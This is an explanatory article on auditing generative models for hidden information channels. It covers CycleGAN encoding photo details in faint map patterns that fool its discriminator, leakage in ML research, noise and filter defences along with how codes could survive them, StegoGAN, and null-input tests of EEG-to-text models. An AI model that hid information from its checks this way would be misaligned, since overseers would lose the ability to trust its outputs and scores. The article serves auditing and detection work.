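# Auditing Generative Models for Unintended Information Channels

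## What an unintended information channel is

An image-generating system converts an aerial photograph into a street map and then redraws the photograph from the map. The redrawn photograph has the same pattern of black dots on a white roof as the original, although the map shows that roof as plain grey.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a case involving CycleGAN, a system that turns pictures of one kind into pictures of another. The system turned an aerial photograph into a map, then rebuilt the photograph from the map, including black dots on a roof that looked plain gray in the map. The photograph was new to the system, so memory of the training pictures cannot account for the dots. The paper traces such details to a faint pattern in the map, nearly invisible to the eye. The pattern is an unintended information channel, a route by which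 information about the target (whatever the model has to predict or reproduce) reaches a model's output although the designers did not mean it to. An audit is a planned check of data, computation or internal representations for such a route. Audits matter because such a channel usually makes a system look better than it is, and people then mistake the score for ability.

### Intended and unintended channels

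Broadly, a channel is anything through which one quantity comes to depend on another, and every generative model needs some. Whether a channel is unintended depends on what the designers wanted, and the distinction can be subtle. CycleGAN's training penalises the system when the photograph redrawn from the map differs from the original, so the designers wanted the map to carry information about the photograph. They hoped this information would be in the visible content, such as roads and buildings. The same image file therefore holds both an intended channel and an unintended one, so an auditor has to write down at the start which input is legitimate and in what form.

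An image translator such as CycleGAN renders a picture from one class in the style of another, and its legitimate input is the visible content of the source picture. An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predicts each token from those before it. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, state that the output of such a model at a given position may depend only on the inputs up to that position. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, usually guided by a written prompt. Its legitimate inputs are the noise and the prompt.

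All these models also draw on information stored in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model may well have learned that warehouses tend to have flat roofs, and using such general knowledge is legitimate. But if the weights hold the answer to the specific item the model is being tested on, they are an unintended channel.

### When a result is too good for its input

Auditors can use information theory to determine how good an output can be before it becomes suspicious. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among N equally likely outcomes has an entropy of log₂ N bits. If the N outcomes are not equally likely, the entropy is lower. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

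Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities X and Y, it is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty after. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

The data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Processing Y cannot add information about X that Y lacked. For example, software that sharpens a blurred number plate can make faint digits easier to read, but if the blur has wiped out a digit, the software can only guess a plausible one.

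Let X be the target, Y the legitimate input and Z the model's output. If Z carries more information about X than Y does, then X → Y → Z is not a Markov chain, and Z must depend on X by a route other than Y.

Take an invented case. Suppose that the visible map, together with everything one could fairly know about roofs, leaves 16 equally likely roof patterns. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a guess succeeds one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. Over a large number of new photographs, however, the system draws the right pattern 95% of the time. Fano's inequality turns this error rate into a limit on the uncertainty that can remain once the output is known:

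H(X|Z) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(N − 1)

Here e is the error rate, N is the number of possible patterns, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The term h(e) measures the uncertainty over whether the output is right, and the other term measures the uncertainty over which of the remaining 15 patterns is the true one if it is wrong. With e = 0.05 they come to about 0.29 and 0.20 bits, or 0.48 bits together, so the output has removed at least 4 − 0.48 ≈ 3.5 bits of uncertainty. The 4 bits are the uncertainty that remained given the visible map, so the information that reduced it must have arrived by another route. A success rate of 50% would still require about 1 bit from that route, and a rate of 6.25% would require none.

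The calculation is accurate only if the 4-bit figure it starts from is correct. If nine roofs in ten had the same pattern, a system that always drew that pattern would succeed 90% of the time without a channel. Nobody knows the remaining uncertainty this precisely for real photographs or prose. A score below the ceiling also doesn't rule out a channel, because the channel may be weak or the model may use it badly. Even when the test detects a channel, a bound in bits doesn't show where it is.

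Even a rough upper bound on predictive accuracy is useful. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, recommend that researchers work out such bounds for the tasks in their field and be more sceptical of claims to exceed them.

### Leakage in predictive modelling

People who build predictive models, such as those that estimate a diagnosis from a table of records, met this problem well before generative models became common. They call it leakage, which means training or testing a model with information that would not be available when the model is used in practice. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The paper points to controversies over public data-mining contests held in 2010 and 2011, and proposes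 a strict separation between learning and prediction as the main safeguard.

Their account divides leaks into those that come through features (the columns of the table) and those that come through training examples (the rows). *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a feature leak in a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, which included antibiotics among its inputs. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the column partly contains the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a leak through examples in a study of tissue images. The study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its training and test sets contained different images of the same patients.

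Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. A May 2024 version of the table, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, raises the count to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. Roth (2026) still cites that total in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*

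These totals are a lower bound and cannot serve as a rate, because they depend on which fields researchers have checked and how thoroughly. The share of papers with errors varies widely between reviews: 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction, 18 of 122 in one of neuroimaging. Most reviewers also read only the papers, not the code. The essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* hypothesizes that 650 is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample.

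The closest look at a single field is Kapoor and Narayanan's examination of 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all of which had published their complete code and data. They found errors in four, which were the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of them. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Twelve papers are a small sample, but the surprising results were the ones with leaks, as the argument about ceilings would lead one to expect.

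Leaks differ greatly in how much they affect test scores. Roth ran clean and deliberately leaky versions of the same workflow on 2,047 tabular datasets and compared the AUC. Rescaling the columns with averages that include the test rows, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing model settings by their test scores added 0.040 on average and raised the AUC in 92% of datasets. In that case the information passes through the researcher, who sees the test scores and acts on them. Copies of test rows in the training data added more than 0.07 at the most extreme settings, and the gains were largest for the models best able to memorise single rows. Roth leaves open whether the same order holds for images and text.

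Some of what this literature calls leakage involves no channel. Kapoor and Narayanan include biased test sets among their eight types of leakage, and cite a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Leaving them out made the test easier but gave the model no information about the answers. The omission is an artefact, meaning a feature of the data, the test or the procedure that raises a score for reasons other than the ability the score should measure. An unintended channel that raises a score is also an artefact, one in which an auditor can trace a piece of information from the target to the output. It is often disputed which features count as artefacts, especially when a model has found a real regularity that nobody had in mind.

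### Where a channel can sit and how to look for it

The literature on leakage deals mostly with data, which is still the most obvious place for a channel in a generative model. For example, the training text may contain the answer to a test question. A channel can also exist in the computation. Kim and colleagues found one in their own software, where two operations that aligned the text were each correct alone but together exposed one future token to a model whose task was to predict it. A fault like this makes the prediction task easier without causing a crash, so the training metrics improve, and the problem appears only when the model has to generate text by itself.

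The remaining place is an intermediate representation, which is anything a system computes between its input and its final output, such as a set of activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers), an image or a stretch of text. An intermediate representation is a bottleneck if all information from one part of the system to the next has to pass through it, as with the map between the two halves of CycleGAN.

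An auditor can do four things:

- Corrupt an input or an intermediate representation, for example with faint noise, and measure how much the output changes. If noise that leaves the visible content intact ruins the output, the output depended on something other than the visible content.
- Replace the real input with a null input, such as pure noise, shuffled data or a blank. If the score survives, the model was getting its information elsewhere.
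- Search the training data for test items and close variants of them, or the code for steps that mix what should stay apart.
- Read the internal representations, usually with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a property from another model's activations.

The results support different conclusions. Corruption and replacement show whether the output depends on a piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present somewhere in the model, but not whether the model uses it. A search of the training data shows that the model had a chance to learn an answer.

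### Why a clean verdict needs a positive control

An audit may find nothing because there is no channel or because the check doesn't work. To tell these apart, the auditor runs a positive control, in which they plant a channel on purpose and trust the check's clean results only if it finds the planted channel.

Kim and colleagues nearly published three false verdicts before they adopted this rule. Their test feeds a language model two texts that differ only in the last token and compares the activations at all earlier positions. Any difference there means that information has travelled backwards from the last token. Three saved models of the Falcon-H1 family showed a difference of exactly zero in every layer, which looked like a perfect result. But when the team planted 24 faults in these models, the test found none of them. As loaded on the team's machines, the models produced plausible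 numbers but gave identical outputs for different inputs, so the test could not find a difference. The team did not establish the cause and draws no conclusion about whether the models themselves are sound. On eight other models, the same test found all 192 planted faults and identified the right layer each time, so a difference of zero in those models does count as evidence that no information travels backwards.

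Planting channels as a control helps an auditor judge how much a clean verdict should change their estimate. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance of a channel, and the check never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nine in ten planted channels, and real ones are no harder to find, a clean verdict lowers the estimate to about 4%. If it finds none of the planted channels, a clean verdict leaves the estimate at 30%.

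Researchers can also vary how much information a planted channel carries. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) does this for concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-named concepts and then derive their answer from those concepts alone. The study uses artificial data in which the correct answer depends partly on the true concepts and partly on an extra term that represents the leak. Two settings control how much information the extra term carries. Researchers can then test whether a proposed measure of leakage rises as the planted leak grows, which is a stricter test than whether it detects a single leak.

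A control shows only that an audit can detect channels similar to the planted ones under the same test conditions. Kim and colleagues ran their first audits on 48-token texts. They later found a real fault in two released models that starts to leak only at 128 tokens in one and 256 in the other, so a 48-token test could not have detected it.

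## Signals hidden in generated images

CycleGAN is a good first case because it is simple enough for an auditor to trace the hidden signal from the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) to the pixels that carry it. Since 2017, several groups have measured that signal, tried to block it, or used it.

### How CycleGAN works

Training an image translator usually requires matched pairs, such as a photograph and a map of the same place. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN for cases where no such pairs exist. It needs only a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, which may show different places.

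The system consists of four neural networks. Two are generators: F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and G turns a map y into a photograph Gy. The other two are discriminators, one for maps and one for photographs, which learn to classify an image as real or generated. Training repeats these steps:

1. F turns a photograph x into a map, and the map discriminator rates how real the map looks.
2. G turns that map back into a photograph, GFx. The cycle-consistency loss measures how far GFx differs from x, pixel by pixel.
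3. The same happens in the other direction, from a real map y to a photograph Gy and back to a map FGy.
4. The training procedure adjusts F and G so that the discriminators make more errors and the cycle differences shrink. It also adjusts the discriminators so that they make fewer errors.

The generators' total loss is

L = L_GAN(maps) + L_GAN(photographs) + λ · ( E‖GFx − x‖₁ + E‖FGy − y‖₁ )

The two L_GAN terms are low when generated images pass as real. E is the average over training images, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. λ is the weight on the cycle differences, and Zhu and colleagues used λ = 10 throughout.

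The discriminators alone can't ensure that a map matches its photograph, because they never receive the two together. F could satisfy the map discriminator by turning each photograph into a realistic map of somewhere else. The cycle loss is meant to prevent this, on the assumption that G can restore the photograph only if the map matches it.

Zhu and colleagues point out that each round trip amounts to an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through an intermediate representation. In CycleGAN, that representation has to look like a map.

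### Why the loss rewards a hidden signal

The design assumes that the two translations are inverses of each other, so that photographs and maps match one to one. In practice, as Chu and colleagues note, a single map fits a vast number of photographs, which differ, for example, in roof colour or the position of trees. Photographs have higher entropy than maps, so G cannot restore a photograph exactly from a map that contains only what maps normally show.

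The generated map can hold far more information than its visible content needs, because it has as many pixels as the photograph. Only the map discriminator discourages the generator from using this extra capacity, and it can penalise only the differences from real maps that it detects.

Suppose a certain roof pixel is black in one photograph out of five and white in the other four, and nothing visible on the map indicates which. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), G does best by always painting white, with an average error of 0.2. Now suppose F darkens the matching map pixel by 1/256 whenever the roof pixel is black, and G amplifies that difference into a change from white to black. The error drops to zero and, with λ = 10, the pixel's contribution to the loss drops from 2 to 0. The map discriminator is unlikely to detect a difference of 1/256, so training, which lowers the total loss,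 favours this encoding over always painting white. However, G must amplify its input 256 times, so a random change of 1/256 on the map would add or erase a dot.

The same can happen when the translation starts from a map. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the place names printed on maps have no counterpart in aerial photographs. When the model translates a map into a photograph and back, it can restore the correct town names even though none are visible in the photograph.

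This explanation doesn't require intent, although writers have described the case in terms of cheating from the start. Chu and colleagues wrote that the model learns to "cheat", in quotation marks, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the model "finds a loophole". Taken literally, such words suggest that the system understood what its designers wanted and evaded it. The designers wanted a meaningful map, but the loss requires only that the map pass as real and that the photograph be recoverable. A faint code satisfies both requirements.

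### The audit of 2017

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN for 500 epochs (passes through the data) on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then examined the result.

They first gave the system photographs from outside the training set and compared each one with its reconstruction. Details invisible on the map reappeared in nearly every reconstruction, and the same happened in models they trained on other kinds of images. G receives only the map, so under the information budget set out earlier, the map must contain any detail too specific to guess, such as the dots on the roof. The argument relies on judging by eye that the dots are not visible on the map, and it doesn't establish what form the information takes.

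**Contrast amplification.** Adaptive histogram equalisation stretches the contrast around each pixel, so that a difference of one or two brightness levels becomes visible. Chu and colleagues applied it to a generated map and a real one. It revealed fine texture in areas of the generated map that had looked empty, and the real map did not have this extra texture. The comparison matters because the technique also amplifies harmless variation. Even so, the texture need not carry information, since a generator may leave faint patterns in its output for reasons unrelated to the photograph.

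**Noise.** To find out whether G depends on the texture, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = E‖G(Fx + z) − GFx‖₁

Chu and colleagues averaged V over 50 photographs while varying the amplitude ε of the noise and its spatial correlation σ, which controls how smoothly the noise varies from pixel to pixel. V was already close to its maximum at ε = 3/256, or three brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too little for a person to see. V fell quickly to its minimum once σ reached 2, so smooth noise hardly affected the reconstruction. They concluded that most of the information is in a low-amplitude, high-frequency signal, meaning one that changes from one pixel to the next.

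V is limited as evidence because it compares the noisy reconstruction with the clean reconstruction, not with the original photograph. It therefore measures how sensitive G is to noise, not how much information about x G recovers. A generator that amplified fine texture could have a high V even if the map held no hidden information. The result for smooth noise rules out a generator that reacts strongly to every disturbance, but not one that is sensitive only to high-frequency noise. It also does not show that G ignores roads and buildings, because smooth noise of a few levels leaves them visible.

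JPEG compression saves space by discarding much of an image's fine detail. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction, which confirms that G relies on detail most viewers would not miss. The test is easy to repeat, but Chu and colleagues give no compression setting or error figure, so the result is only qualitative.

They then made two copies of one photograph and edited a tree onto a grass field in each, at a different place. F produced a map for each copy, and subtracting the unedited photograph's map from each left two faint patterns, Δ′ and Δ″. When they added both patterns to the original map, G drew both trees and no unexpected artefacts. This is the only step that traces known content from the photograph, through the faint pattern, to the output. The result also suggests that the patterns are small enough for G to respond to them almost linearly. A numerical check supported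 this, since scaling Δ′ or Δ″ changed the output roughly in proportion.

The code is complicated, however. Each pattern spread well beyond the tree's location, although G still drew the tree when the distant pixels were masked out. Adding Δ′ to the map of an entirely different photograph did not always produce a tree, and sometimes produced artefacts. A pattern's meaning evidently depends on what surrounds it, so an auditor can't compile a dictionary of patterns and look for them in other maps. The evidence is also limited because it comes from only two edits.

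**Adversarial examples.** An adversarial example is an input with a small, calculated change that forces a network to give a chosen output. Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph x* and an unrelated map y, then used gradient descent to adjust the map in small steps that reduced the error ‖Gy − x*‖. A faint change to virtually any map was enough to make G produce the target. On its own, this shows only that an outsider can steer G, which is true of many networks. It bears on the hidden signal because the cycle loss has nearly the same form as this error. Training adjusts F to produce maps from which G will generate a given photograph, so F is in effect a generator of adversarial examples. Training also adjusts G, and the change needed to force a target photograph became smaller as training went on, whereas an ordinary attack does not make the network easier to manipulate.

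The steps are more convincing together because each provides evidence that the others lack. The unseen photographs show that the map contains the information, contrast amplification shows where it could be stored, and the noise test shows that G depends on that part of the image. The tree edits link particular patterns to particular content, which V cannot do. If any one step were missing, a reader could still attribute the other results to a fragile generator or meaningless texture.

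### Blocking the signal during training

Chu and colleagues suggested that a network that could not hide information might have to learn a more meaningful correspondence between photographs and maps. Testing this means blocking the signal during training, when adding noise to the map changes what F and G can learn. Adding noise after training only shows what G relies on.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, tried two methods. One adds Gaussian noise to the map before G reconstructs the photograph, so a faint code no longer reliably lowers the cycle loss. They set the noise by eye, at the lowest level that removed details such as road texture from the reconstruction. The other method, guess loss, adds another discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the reconstruction.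 They reasoned that CycleGAN's usual discriminators cannot detect a hidden code because they never receive a real and a generated image with the same content.

They also proposed two measures. The first, reconstruction honesty (RH), applies to maps that use a fixed set of colours. It replaces each pixel of the generated map with the nearest permitted colour, which wipes out faint variation, and compares the reconstruction errors:

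RH = average of ( ‖G⌊Fx⌋ − x‖ − ‖GFx − x‖ )

Here ⌊Fx⌋ is the map after the replacement. If G relies only on the visible map, cleaning up the colours should make no difference and RH should be near zero. The second measure, noise sensitivity (SN), resembles V but squares the differences and sums them over a range of noise levels.

Bashkirova and colleagues compared CycleGAN with two other image translators, UNIT and MUNIT. UNIT encodes both kinds of image in a shared internal representation. MUNIT separates an image's content from its style, and Bashkirova and colleagues added a cycle loss to it for these tests. One dataset pairs frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V with label maps, which colour every pixel by the type of object. Another pairs aerial photographs with Google maps. Lower scores are better on both measures. The published version of the paper adds the row that combines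 both methods.

| Model | Game frames: RH | Game frames: SN | Aerial photographs: RH | Aerial photographs: SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| CycleGAN + noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| CycleGAN + guess loss | 11.4 | 212.6 | 7.5 | 235.4 |
| CycleGAN + both | 6.1 | 150.6 | −0.5 | 238.3 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 361.5 | 19.6 | 528.2 |
| MUNIT + cycle loss | 2.5 | 244.9 | 21.4 | 687.3 |

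On the game frames, both methods lowered both scores substantially. The images are consistent with the scores. Plain CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet still restored the car perfectly. In the model trained with noise, road markings in the reconstruction moved from their original positions to where G would put them given only the label map. The model trained with guess loss still passed on some hidden information about road markings.

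On the aerial photographs, using both methods together reduced RH to zero, within its margin of variation, but reduced SN by only 5%. Either a hidden signal remained that survives the change of colours, or most of the sensitivity had another cause. On the game frames, UNIT had a low RH and a high SN, but its translations were poor, with a labelling accuracy of 8% compared with CycleGAN's 23%. If a model already reconstructs images badly, changing the colours can't make the reconstructions much worse, so a low RH doesn't necessarily mean that the model hides no signal.

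The comparison has other problems. In the guess-loss runs, Bashkirova and colleagues also cut the weights on the cycle loss from 10 to between 1 and 2, which by itself reduces the reward for hiding anything. They report that plain CycleGAN with lower weights translated the game frames unreliably, but they give no RH or SN values for it. One peer reviewer, whose comments NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, called the measures "quite ad-hoc" but sensible, and pointed out that training with noise should directly improve a score for resistance to noise.

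Blocking the signal improved the translation itself only slightly where photographs had to become maps. Labelling accuracy on the game frames rose from 23% to 24%, compared with 40% for a translator trained on matched pairs. The gain was larger in a third dataset, which replaces one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose. Adding noise there reduced the error by about a third, probably because an image of the second actor can show the full pose, so visible content can replace the hidden code once noise disrupts it. A map cannot show roof texture, however the translator is trained.

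### What the signal costs in practice

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, studied a case in which the hidden signal corrupts training data. They wanted examples for StarDist, a network that outlines cell nuclei in microscope images. Labelling nuclei by hand is slow, so they drew artificial masks, with ellipses for nuclei, and used CycleGAN to turn the masks into images. In an extreme case, the image showed only one nucleus, yet CycleGAN's other generator restored the mask from it almost perfectly, including all the missing nuclei. The discriminator does little to prevent this, because an image with fewer nuclei still looks real.

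The proposed remedy is a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad features of an image and removes the fine ones. The filter uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses, to rewrite an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. It then sets the coefficients for the highest 50% of frequencies to zero and converts the result back into an image. The filter applies only to images entering the cycle loss, so the discriminators still receive the unfiltered versions.

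Utz and colleagues then trained StarDist on the generated images, paired with the masks that CycleGAN had reconstructed from them, and tested it on real images with human labels. On the more varied of their two datasets, the filter raised precision, the share of StarDist's detections that were correct, from 74.3% to 94.0%. Recall, the share of real nuclei that StarDist found, fell from 63.7% to 61.1%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 68.6% to 74.0%, and from 43.3% to 67.4% under a stricter rule for how closely an outline must match. One would expect this pattern if the original masks had trained StarDist to mark nuclei where the image shows none. On the more uniform dataset, F1 rose from 92.1% to 94.1%, or from 77.3% to 85.7% under the stricter rule, but the variation between the three training runs was at least as large as the gain.

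After the filter blocked the signal, the images still lacked some nuclei from their original masks, but the reconstructed masks now left out the same nuclei. The reconstructed masks therefore matched the images, which was enough because the training pairs used those masks.

The study also shows that performance on a later task is a poor measure of whether a channel has closed. Utz and colleagues tried a denoising network in place of the filter. Some hidden information still got through, since the masks contained nuclei absent from the images. Yet under the looser rule, F1 was 74.7%, slightly above the filter's score. With added Gaussian noise, the masks and images agreed, which suggests the hidden signal was gone. But training became unstable, and F1 averaged 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs.

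### Using the signal to find content with no counterpart

Wu and colleagues use the hidden signal to identify content that one type of image contains but the other cannot show, which they call unmatchable. If a cycle-trained model has to hide place names in order to restore them, then photographs cannot show place names. Unmatchable content also causes another problem, because a generator trained on maps with place names will invent names for new maps to make them look real.

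StegoGAN moves the hidden signal from the pixels to a place where researchers can inspect it. When it translates a map into a photograph, a small extra network scores each internal feature at each location from 0 to 1 for how unmatchable it is. StegoGAN draws the photograph from the matchable part alone and sets the rest aside. It then adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy any code in the pixels, and rebuilds the map from the noisy photograph and the features it set aside. A penalty keeps most scores close to zero, since otherwise the model could send everything through the set-aside features. After training, StegoGAN has no set-aside features when it translates a new photograph into a map, so it should add no place names.

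The tests used training sets in which only the target images contained a certain class of object, and test sets in which neither side did, so any instance in the output was false. For brain scans, the source images showed healthy brains, while 60% of the target images showed tumours. On 335 pairs of healthy scans, a separate tumour-detection network found false tumour in 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels for CycleGAN and 1.1 for StegoGAN. On Google maps, StegoGAN drew no false motorways, whatever the proportion of motorways in the training maps. On French maps, where place names were the class found only in the target images, StegoGAN got 66.1% of pixels nearly right, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best of the other methods.

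The scores are the most interesting part for an auditor because they show, roughly, what in one kind of image cannot be expressed in the other. With the settings that Wu and colleagues used for the French maps, the marked areas covered 81% of the place-name pixels, but only 26% of the marked area was text. Much of the rest was rivers and main roads, which do appear in photographs but vary in appearance. When they placed the scores deeper in the network, the share of text in the marked area rose to 60%, but the coverage of place-name pixels fell to 60%.

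The weight of the penalty matters even more. With a weight of 0.3, StegoGAN drew no false motorways, while at 0.6 it drew them in 19 of every 10,000 pixels. At 0.1 it drew almost none, but the maps were much less realistic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as unmatchable is subjective, since any two sets of images differ on close inspection. They also describe Steganomaly, an earlier method that applies similar ideas to medical images. It trains a cycle on healthy brain scans, removes the high frequencies from the intermediate image, and treats areas with a large reconstruction error as possible abnormalities.

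### Cycle losses in recent work

The problem persists in newer generators because researchers have carried the cycle loss over to them. *CycleDiff* (2025) applies it to diffusion models for unpaired translation and compares images partly through the internal features of another network. *Multi-Domain Brain Vessel Segmentation Through Feature Disentanglement* (2025) uses it to translate between types of brain scan. *Anchoring on Reality* (2026), on the transfer of make-up between portraits, observes that cycle objectives "primarily verify source recoverability". A hidden signal can satisfy these objectives because a source can be recoverable from an image that does not visibly show it.

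A recent medical study shows how easily an evaluation can miss hidden signals. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) translates CT scans of the brain, which show bone clearly, into MR images, which show soft tissue. It replaces the usual cycle penalty with one that responds more strongly to small errors, up to nearly eight times as strongly for errors of about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 102 training images and 9 test images, the mean squared error against real MR images fell from 0.0346 to 0.0275, but this measure doesn't test whether the generated images contain hidden signals.

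A penalty that reacts more to small errors increases the reward for restoring fine detail, and a hidden code is one way to restore it. It is unknown whether this model uses one, because all three of the study's measures compare the synthetic MR image with a real one. A code with an amplitude of three levels in 256, the noise level that nearly maximised V in 2017, would add only about 0.0005 to the mean squared error. An auditor could easily settle the question by adding faint noise to the synthetic MR image, or filtering it, and checking whether the model can still recover the CT scan.

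### Where these tests can mislead

Adding noise to an image reduces how much information a hidden signal can carry, but not to zero. According to Wu and colleagues, many researchers nonetheless regard the signal as a quirk that a little noise or blur easily fixes. For Gaussian noise, a code can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per pixel value, where S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise. A code with a tenth of the noise's amplitude has S/N = 0.01, so it can carry up to about 0.007 bits per value, or about 1,400 bits over the 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour image. At 16 bits per position, this would be enough to record where 88 trees stand. Only an ideal code reaches the limit, and a trained network may fall far short of it. However, F and G can adapt to noise that is present throughout training, for instance by spreading each detail over many pixels.

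A low-pass filter removes all frequencies above a cutoff and none below it. If filtering the cell images destroys a reconstruction, the hidden information was in the high frequencies. If the reconstruction survives, the information may be in lower frequencies. This matters most when the filter is part of training, because training can then push the generators to use the frequencies that remain. Utz and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they compared masks and images by eye, and would have noticed a missing nucleus more readily than a slight change of outline.

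Systems that hide pictures on purpose provide evidence that a code can move to different frequencies. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) analyses 83,050 images from 11 such systems by subtracting the original image from the version with the hidden picture. Most of the systems hide pictures mainly in middle and high frequencies, but giving more weight to one term in the loss of a system called HiNet pushes it further towards the high frequencies. CycleGAN's generated maps have no clean version to subtract, so auditors have to rely on indirect measures such as V and RH.

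Finally, sensitivity to noise can come from an ordinary fragile decoder rather than a hidden signal. Bashkirova and colleagues found that UNIT was highly sensitive even when it translated a label map into a game frame and back. A frame can visibly show everything in a label map, so there is little need for a hidden signal. The same doubt applies to their claim that a hidden signal appears even in the actor dataset, where one image can fully determine the other, because that claim is based on measurements of translation error and noise sensitivity.

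To tell whether the faint pattern carries hidden details or the decoder is just fragile, an auditor has to check what happens to specific content. One way is to measure the error against the original photograph before and after adding noise, counting only details that the visible map does not show. Another is to swap the faint patterns between two maps that look nearly the same. If the dots on the roof move with the pattern, the pattern carries them, whereas a fragile decoder would produce only damage. The tree edits of 2017 were a small version of this test.

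Systems that hide messages deliberately could also provide the positive control that these audits mostly lack. *From Pixel Modification to Generative Synthesis*, a survey of data hiding in images, describes one such system, S-CycleGAN, which embeds messages during unpaired translation. By planting a message of known size and frequency, an auditor could measure how faint a signal the noise test detects and check whether a low-frequency message gets past the filter. If it does, a clean result from that filter is weak evidence that a model has no hidden messages when its generators were trained with the same filter between them.

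## Replacing the input to see whether the output depends on it

The noise tests on CycleGAN disturb an intermediate image slightly and measure how much worse the output gets. A null-input test instead replaces the real input altogether. Researchers have used such tests to show that some systems said to read text or pictures from brain recordings make little use of the recordings.

### The procedure

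A complete test has four steps:

1. Choose a null input that has the same format as the real input but contains no information about the target.
2. Run the trained model on the null input, and keep everything else the same, including the test items, the generation settings, the random seeds and the scoring.
3. Train a second model on null inputs paired with the true targets, and test it on null inputs.
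4. Compare both scores with the original one, allowing for the variation between runs.

Running the trained model on noise shows whether that model's output depends on its input. A drop in the score is hard to interpret, though, because the noise may be unlike the training data and may disrupt the model. A model retrained on noise has adapted to it, so its score shows how well a model can do on the test without the real input. If that score matches the original model's, the real input gave no measurable advantage.

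An earlier version of this test comes from language processing. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, researchers trained systems on the second sentence alone and found that they did far better than guessing on several datasets. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues in them, such as the negations they often used when they had to write a contradiction.

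### Text from brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that turn these recordings into images, text or audio. A reliable system could help people who have lost the ability to speak.

Wang and Ji published an influential EEG-to-text model in 2022. It uses ZuCo, a collection of recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An eye tracker shows which word a person is looking at, so researchers can cut the EEG into one piece per word. They reduce each piece to 840 numbers, and an encoder network converts these into a form that BART, a pretrained language model, can use to write the sentence.

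Wang and Ji evaluated the model with teacher forcing, which gives it the true previous words, instead of its own predictions, at each step. If the sentence is "The film was not very good", the model receives "The film was not very" before predicting the last word, and a language model can often predict that word without any EEG. A wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones, because the next step again starts from the true text. Teacher forcing is a standard way to train language models, but nobody has the true words when a patient is trying to communicate. At test time, it is therefore an unintended channel from the target to the output.

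In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues trained this design on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both, with and without teacher forcing. The table gives their results for BART on one selection of the ZuCo data. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of generated words that appear in the correct sentence, and BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words. Higher scores are better for both.

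| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1, teacher forcing | BLEU-4, teacher forcing | BLEU-1, no teacher forcing | BLEU-4, no teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 7.27 | 13.69 | 0.32 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 7.29 | 13.87 | 0.25 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 7.12 | 14.05 | 0.41 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 7.12 | 14.22 | 0.39 |

The model trained on EEG performed no worse when it received noise instead, so its output hardly depended on its input. The model trained on noise did as well as the one trained on EEG. Teacher forcing nearly tripled BLEU-1 in every row of the results table.

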